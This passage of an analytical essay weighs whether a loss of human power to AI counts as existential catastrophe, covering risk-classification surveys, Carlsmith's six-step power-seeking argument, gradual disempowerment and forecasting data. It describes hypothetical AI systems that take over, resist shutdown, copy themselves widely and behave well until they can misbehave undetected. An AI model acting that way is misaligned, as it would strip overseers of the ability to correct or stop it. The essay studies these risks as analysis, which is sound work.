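Many specialists would find the European order surprising. In 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race" (Beard and Torres 2024, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*). Greaves names nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, along with advanced AI, among the most worrying sources of existential risk.

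Willis and colleagues assessed six dangers:

| Danger | Worst consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | billions of deaths, possibly extinction | estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Pandemics | mass death and social disruption | natural outbreaks will increase | strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
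| Climate change | deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | less than 1% for warming above 4°C | good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Supervolcanoes | worldwide damage to nature and food supplies | about once in 15,000 years | clear that eruptions happen, limited on global effects |
| Large asteroids | possible extinction | about once in 10 million years | geological and astronomical records |
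| AI | worsens other risks, may disempower humans | deeply uncertain | very little |

The European panel rated armed conflicts as crushing, and only their "trans-generational" scope kept them out of the existential category. That rating is sensible for most wars, since even the world wars ended and the countries that fought them recovered within a few decades.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. Specialists who worry about extinction think of an all-out nuclear war, in which smoke could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The entry "armed conflicts" covers such a war, but also every border skirmish. Engineered pandemics had no entry of their own. "Environmental degradation" is just as broad, but the term suggests something that continues and gets worse, while a conflict sounds like something that ends.

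There may also be real disagreement about recovery. Someone who thinks a nuclear war would leave enough people to rebuild should rate it trans-generational. But if the entry had been "a nuclear war that ends most farming for several years", the panel might well have grouped it with environmental degradation.

### Direct causes, contributing factors and combinations

A *direct cause* could bring about an existential catastrophe largely by itself, as a large enough asteroid could. A *contributing factor* makes such a catastrophe more likely but isn't enough to produce one. Drought, for example, might increase tension between two nuclear powers. In a *combination of crises*, or polycrisis, several events together could produce the catastrophe, though none would be enough alone.

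Willis and colleagues describe two ways the collapse of civilisation could later lead to extinction. Survivors might no longer be able to deflect an asteroid, or they might still have nuclear material and dangerous germs but no institutions to control them. If a war destroyed the world's space agencies and an asteroid killed the survivors' descendants 300 years later, the asteroid would be the direct cause, but people might have stopped it had there been no war.

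Contributing factors can matter more than direct causes. If F is the factor and E an existential catastrophe, the amount of risk that the factor adds is

P(F) × [P(E | F) − P(E | not F)]

The difference in brackets must reflect what F causes, not just what tends to happen alongside it. In an invented example, severe warming has a 10% chance of occurring this century and would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe from 2% to 4%, mainly by making war more likely. It therefore adds 0.2 percentage points of existential risk. An asteroid about three kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once in 10 million years, which is a 0.001% chance per century. Even if every such impact caused extinction, the warming in the example would add 200 times as much risk.

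Ord also separates direct risks from "risk factors" and gives priority to the direct ones. Cremer and Kemp object that whether a risk counts as direct depends largely on whether somebody has told a complete story about how it kills everyone. This can favour speculative dangers, because there is less evidence to contradict the story. Climate scientists know enough about warming to see the gaps in any account of how it leads to extinction, but nobody has the data to check a similar account of a machine that doesn't exist yet.

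Cremer and Kemp call the question "Is this an existential risk?" naive. They would ask how much a process increases the chance of extinction in a given state of the world, and by what plausible route. This question is better but harder to answer, because an expert has to estimate two probabilities for events that have never happened. The category could also become too wide. Corruption and poverty probably make almost every disaster worse, and if that were enough to make them existential, the word would no longer help anyone set priorities. Distinguishing direct causes from contributing factors is still useful for describing how a risk works, as long as nobody treats the distinction as a ranking.

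When experts rate risks one at a time, it is hard to account for risks that contribute to other risks or combine with them. Suppose a panelist expects degraded farmland to lead to a war over water, and expects the war to cause most of the deaths. When she rates environmental degradation, she has to decide whether to include those deaths or count them only under armed conflicts. Counting them only under armed conflicts makes degradation look mild, although preventing it would have prevented the war, while counting them under both makes one catastrophe look like two. The European questionnaire had no rule for this, so panelists may have made different choices. It also had no question about likelihood, so nobody could record that one risk makes another more probable.

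### The turn towards global systems

Researchers have been moving away from lists of separate dangers. Beard and Torres call this the third wave of research on existential risk. The first wave grew out of hopes of transforming humanity through technology, and the second out of longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations. Researchers in the third draw on disaster research, environmental science and public policy, and spend less time on ethics.

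In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues analysed 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. They report that early work assessed each large hazard separately, most clearly in *The Precipice*, and that critics came to find this too simple. Many of the critics divide a risk into four parts, as disaster researchers do. In a heatwave, the *hazard* is the heat, the *exposure* is the number of people it affects, and the *vulnerability* is how poorly they cope, for instance because they are old or have no cooling. The *response* is what people do about the heat, which can make things worse, as when everyone turns on the air conditioning and the power grid fails.

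This approach changes which risks look dangerous. Cremer and Kemp point out that a volcanic eruption much smaller than a supereruption could be catastrophic if it hit vulnerable infrastructure and the failures spread. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a classification by Avin and colleagues that starts from the systems people depend on and how failures spread between them. Food supply, for example, could fail because of war, drought, plant disease or volcanic ash, so protecting it helps against all four.

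The Joint Research Centre has since also looked for drivers that influence several risks at once, in an analysis of 47 risks summarised in PEER's *How can we prepare to face the risks of today*. Geopolitical instability was the most common driver, followed by weak governance and climate change, with environmental degradation further down the list. This is nearly the reverse of the 2024 survey, where environmental degradation ranked above armed conflicts. The two results are compatible, because a driver can influence many risks without causing the worst of them. But a government that used only the 2024 ratings might overlook how much political conflict contributes to other risks.

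IEEP's *Systemic and complex risk governance for Europe's preparedness and sustainability* (2026) goes further by combining risks into narratives. One describes how extreme weather, water stress and damaged ecosystems affect the energy transition and other systems. A panel could rate such a narrative as a whole, and everyone would at least have the same chain of events in mind. As with the futures wheels, though, each added step makes the whole chain less likely, and panelists can overlook this when the narrative is vivid.

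None of this shows whether environmental damage is existential. That depends on whether the survivors would eventually rebuild, and researchers know much more about how failures spread than about what happens afterwards. Willis and colleagues say the processes by which a civilisation might recover are poorly understood.

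## Whether humans losing power would be existential

The main uncertainty about a loss of human power is whether people could ever take the power back. The survey entry combines events for which the answer differs greatly, so it helps to look at four cases separately.

### Four ways to lose power

People could limit their own power by law. If a river gained legal standing, a mine might have to close, but a later parliament could change the law. Even a worldwide treaty would last only as long as each generation chose to keep it. People might gain on balance from such limits, since the Joint Research Centre points out that humans need healthy ecosystems to survive.

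People could also come to depend on automated systems that they can't switch off without great harm. For example, software might balance a continent's power grid faster than any human could, long after the last engineers who did it by hand had retired. The owners could still replace the software, but they would first need years to train people and rebuild the controls. People would live comfortably unless the software failed, which would be terrible for them.

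In gradual disempowerment, people hand over so many tasks and decisions to AI that they eventually lose their influence over what happens, although no AI system seizes power. The main dispute is whether people could reverse this.

In a takeover, AI systems gain power over people against their will and defend it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup. Power-seeking AI systems would resist attempts to stop them, and they might be better at resisting than people are at stopping them.

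The table places the four cases on the European study's grid.

| Case | Can people reverse it? | Who decides afterwards? | How do people fare? | Scope and severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | yes, by changing the law | humans | some lose land, income or habits | up to trans-generational, endurable |
| Dependence on automated systems | yes, slowly and at great cost | humans, with few good options | well, until a system fails | up to trans-generational, endurable or crushing |
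| Gradual disempowerment | perhaps not after a certain point | AI systems, with humans nominally in charge | anywhere from comfortable to destitute | pan-generational if irreversible, endurable or crushing |
| Takeover | probably not | AI systems | depends on what the systems want | pan-generational if irreversible, endurable or crushing |

Legal limits and dependence would not be existential because people can still change course. But dependence can make the other two ways of losing power more likely, since people who can't run an electrical grid themselves would struggle to resist whoever runs it for them.

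Gradual disempowerment and a takeover could both be existential. But as with plateauing, a comfortable life without influence counts as "crushing" only if severity includes what people have lost.

### How gradual disempowerment would work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, and gives two reasons for this. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work, which protects human interests even where nobody votes. For example, a dictator still needs soldiers, who can refuse to shoot.

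AI could remove the economy's need for people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because she earns money from her own work. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, people stop earning wages, and firms have less reason to produce what people want. A firm that insisted on human oversight of every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go bankrupt.

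Wages might give little warning of a loss of human power. In a simplified model that the researchers adapted from work by Korinek and Suh, wages rise in the early years of automation but collapse before it is complete. Human skills could also decline early. Once people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

States could change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police and soldiers would need its citizens even less. It could also predict and prevent protests. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws, advise on which to pass and interpret them.

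Harmful ideologies have been limited culturally by their tendency to disappear along with the followers they ruined. This limit would no longer apply if AI systems could keep an ideology going without human followers. A small early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, and these became part of the training data for later models. At least one model from another company would slip into the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The researchers say that the harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

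Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to correct the others can just move the problem. For example, if AI takes people's jobs and the state pays them an income, they can still buy food, but they now rely for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

Humans could lose power even if every AI system does what its user asks, because firms, voters and ministries can together produce an outcome that nobody chose.

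The outcome could take two forms. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich or even grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks until most of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. The researchers compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the countries around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

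*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the absolute form of disempowerment from capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen late in this chain, for example by meeting people's needs. Doing so would help against destitution but not against relative disempowerment, because people who live on an allowance may have no say in its size.

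Kulveit and colleagues don't put a probability on any of this, but they cite Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to its extinction, most likely beginning in the 2030s. His estimate is one researcher's opinion, and it is far higher than most forecasts of extinction from AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

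### Decisive and accumulative risks

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is that of a large, abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI turning on humanity. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken society, until an event that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

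She illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which fabricated news has made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop dangerous germs. Constant surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem might be manageable alone, but together they leave society fragile.

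Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, while Kasirzadeh describes a slow process. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because even a slow process may have a point after which recovery is impossible, though it is possible that nobody would recognise this point at the time. Kasirzadeh compares the process with greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. Her diagram also allows for partial recoveries, which would make the overall trend harder to see.

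Both accounts describe gradual change, but Kasirzadeh's ends in collapse. AI systems might stop working along with everything else, which would leave the survivors free to rebuild if they could. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, the economy may keep growing while people lose control of a civilisation that works very well without them. The loss of human power is itself the catastrophe in Kulveit and colleagues' account, whereas it is at most one of the causes in Kasirzadeh's.

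### Why it could be existential even if nobody dies

How good the distant future will be depends on many decisions that nobody has made yet, and some of them will be mistakes. People with power can correct their mistakes, though often slowly and after terrible harm. They abolished slavery, for example, after much of the world had accepted it for thousands of years. If humans lost power, they might see a mistake just as clearly but be unable to correct it.

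In a hypothetical example, there is a 10% chance each century that society makes a serious mistake. If people can correct such mistakes, each one does temporary damage. If nobody ever corrects them, the chance of getting through 20 centuries without a lasting mistake is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The example assumes whoever holds power doesn't correct the mistakes either. That assumption is reasonable for a machine that pursues a fixed goal, but less so for one that cares about people.

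People would lose the ability to choose the purpose of their future, as well as the ability to correct errors. Kulveit and colleagues hold that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if it never lowered the quality of life below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. This is close to Bostrom's argument about plateauing, and a reader who rejects that argument will probably reject this one too.

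The expected-value test that Greaves describes shows how much depends on the new rulers. Suppose that the future is worth 100 points on average while humans keep power, and nothing if humanity dies out. After a permanent loss of power, there is a probability *q* that the future is just as good, and otherwise it is worth 5. Its expected value is then

100 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 + 95 × q

The loss of power is existential if *q* is below about 47% with a threshold of 50%, but only if *q* is below about 5% with a threshold of 90%. Someone who is unsure whether AI would rule well could therefore call it existential or not, depending on the threshold. People who care about the long-term future disagree about where to set the threshold. Some would consider losing a tenth of the future's value a catastrophe, while others would consider that outcome a success because nine tenths would remain.

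### Carlsmith's 95%

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives. It has six steps, all covering the period up to 2070, and he gave each a probability assuming the earlier steps are true.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would gain them | 65% |
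| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

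Multiplying these gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He also warned that the numbers are unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith's estimate depends much more on whether people lose power than on how bad that would be. The first five steps give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment, and the sixth, that this would be existential, lowers the figure only to 5.1%. A reader who gave the sixth step even odds would get 2.7%.

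He admits that he hasn't thought very much about the 95%. The figure also applies to a narrower event than the one in the European survey, because the disempowerment must be permanent and people must not have intended it. Comparing it with the European study's 50% for "crushing" would be meaningless, because the 95% is one person's probability, whereas the 50% is the share of a panel that chose that answer.

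Later work also separates disempowerment from catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists them as separate claims, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates Carlsmith's argument with both steps. The distinction is useful because people can agree that humans may lose power and still disagree about whether that would be a catastrophe.

### Could people take the power back?

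Panelists in the European survey said that people could deactivate machines and limit any rights they gave to nature. The point about rights is convincing, but deactivating machines would depend on people noticing the danger in time and being able to bear the consequences of switching them off.

Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt both. An AI system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because it could not yet get away with misbehaving. Another might copy itself so widely that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. In gradual disempowerment, switching the AI systems off is technically easy, but a country that did it alone would fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more a restriction costs, the harder people will try to get around it.

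Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a better case for optimism. He criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that their scenarios contain feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it, whereas real people form movements, fight over new technology and change their minds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

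Jedlička expects social reactions to AI to send the process in different directions and perhaps reverse it. These reactions could begin before very advanced AI exists. Just as a rumour can bring down a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money, the mere expectation of such AI could cause upheaval. He calls this a "social singularity".

History supports his general point, since people have often resisted what seemed inevitable. But his criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. They also think people can still intervene, for instance by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems may own. They worry that resistance has worked because those in power needed the people who resisted, whereas a strike, for example, wouldn't hurt an employer who has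 no workers.

If they are right, resistance would be effective early but much less so later, so the outcome would depend on whether people act before they lose their leverage. Jedlička's argument is therefore a good reason to think a permanent loss of power is less likely, but it doesn't show that such a loss would be acceptable.

### Could people choose it?

People delegate decisions all the time, and they are often better off for it. A passenger loses nothing valuable by letting a pilot fly the plane. If AI systems make better medical or economic decisions than people do, insisting on human control could cause avoidable deaths.

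Carlsmith largely accepts this. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately, fully understanding what they are doing. Some AI systems might also deserve moral concern and have fair claims to rights. His argument doesn't depend on humans having a deep right to rule over whatever they build.

Whether delegating power would be existential depends mainly on whether people can take it back. A town that lets software manage its water keeps its power if it votes every four years on whether to continue and somebody still knows how to run the pumps. If it gives up the vote, it also decides for future residents. A permanent transfer could still be a good decision, but people could not revisit it, so they would need to be unusually confident before making it.

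Gradual disempowerment doesn't involve even that single decision. A hospital may have good reasons to automate its diagnoses, and a ministry to automate its benefits system, without anyone deciding that humans should stop governing. Many reasonable choices like these may add up to an outcome that nobody would have chosen.

### Does a good future need human rule?

AI systems might create a good future without human direction. One reason for hope is that all sufficiently intelligent beings might come to value the same things, though Carlsmith is sceptical of this. If engineers program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty instead. Intelligent people have also committed many atrocities. But he takes other possibilities more seriously, such as AI systems that cooperate with people for strategic reasons, share some human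 values, or have happy lives of their own.

Whether that last possibility would be existential depends on the definition. Bostrom's covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so a flourishing civilisation of conscious machines might preserve much of what he cares about even if humans had no part in running it. Kasirzadeh refers to "humanity" instead, partly because most public debate does. Under her definition, the same future could be existential if it permanently kept humans from thriving.

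A civilisation of machines could also look successful but be worthless. Kulveit and colleagues recall Bostrom's image of "a Disneyland with no children", a technologically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious to enjoy it. Researchers don't know how to tell which AI systems are conscious, so people couldn't confidently distinguish such a society from a flourishing one before giving up control.

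The objection shows that a loss of human power isn't existential by definition, which supports a probability below 100% for Carlsmith's last step. How far below depends mostly on whether the AI systems came to power with goals that people had understood and approved. In his scenario they did not, so a high probability is reasonable. If AI systems that follow their instructions gradually disempower humans, a good outcome is more plausible, and 95% may be too high.

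### Who holds power now?

Most people have little influence beyond their own lives. A farmer under a dictatorship, for example, might reasonably ask what she would lose if a machine replaced the dictator.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that ordinary people have more power together than any of them has alone. Officials can ignore orders, workers can leave, and citizens can revolt. Even a brutal government has to keep enough people fed and willing to serve it. These limits are weak and have failed to prevent genocides, but oppressive systems have eventually collapsed when they couldn't meet basic human needs. An automated government could escape these limits.

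This reply also applies to a small group that used AI to rule everyone else. Some humans would still hold power, but most people would be as helpless as if machines ruled them. The group might be easier to remove than machines, since its members could quarrel and would eventually die, unless they used AI to keep their successors to the same plan. A questionnaire about "humans" losing power does not cover this case, although it may be just as bad for almost everyone.

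### How speculative are the mechanisms?

No state has ever run without human officials, so Kulveit and colleagues have to argue from partial comparisons, such as oil-rich states. Carlsmith's argument is also hard to test. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* examines the claim behind it, that power helps with so many goals that AI systems with very different objectives would have reason to seek it. Carlsmith uses this claim twice, to argue that AI systems would seek power and that engineers would find it hard to build useful ones that don't. If the claim is false, both steps become much weaker. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on it, because that argument needs only competition between firms and states.

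Carlsmith acknowledges such doubts. He suspects that detailed pictures of the future are generally wrong, and notes that most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote for a large group of governments, finds that current AI systems lack the abilities that a lasting loss of control would require, but that they are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also reports that experts disagree about how likely such a loss is.

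Because the mechanisms are speculative, it is uncertain whether people will lose power. Their speculative nature matters less for whether a permanent loss would be existential. The important exception is permanence, which is a prediction about thousands of years that none of these arguments comes close to proving.

### How the wording moves the answers

Surveys rarely separate a loss of power from extinction. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, joined them in one question for a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues report the results for three versions of it, which they put to different respondents:

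| What the researchers estimated | Median |
|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes either outcome | 10% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause either outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |

The second version describes one way AI could cause the outcome, so its probability can't be higher than that of the first. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. The 2022 edition produced the same two medians, so sampling error is a less likely explanation. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. It may also remind people of dangers they would otherwise have overlooked, in which case the 5% is too low.

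Readers can't tell from any version of the question how much of an answer is about losing power. A researcher who says 5% may mean only extinction and consider disempowerment impossible, or she may mean almost entirely disempowerment. The word "similarly" also limits the question to disempowerment that is about as permanent and severe as extinction. Someone who expects humans to live comfortably under machines forever might therefore leave that future out of her estimate. For these reasons, the answers can't settle whether disempowerment is as bad as extinction.

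*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an *adversarial collaboration* that the Forecasting Research Institute ran after its tournament. In this kind of project, people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 22 people for eight weeks, half of them sceptical about the danger from AI and half of them worried. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 0.1%, while the worried group's was about 20%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse without recovery, so a prosperous humanity without power wouldn't have counted.

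The groups' estimates were much closer for the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including severe declines in human well-being. The sceptics' median was about 30% and the worried group's about 40%. Many sceptics apparently expected AI to develop more slowly, or people to have more time to respond, but didn't think humanity was safe in the long run. Because both the period and the definition changed, the figures don't show how much each contributed to the convergence. Even the wider definition counted harm to people's lives rather than the loss of power itself.
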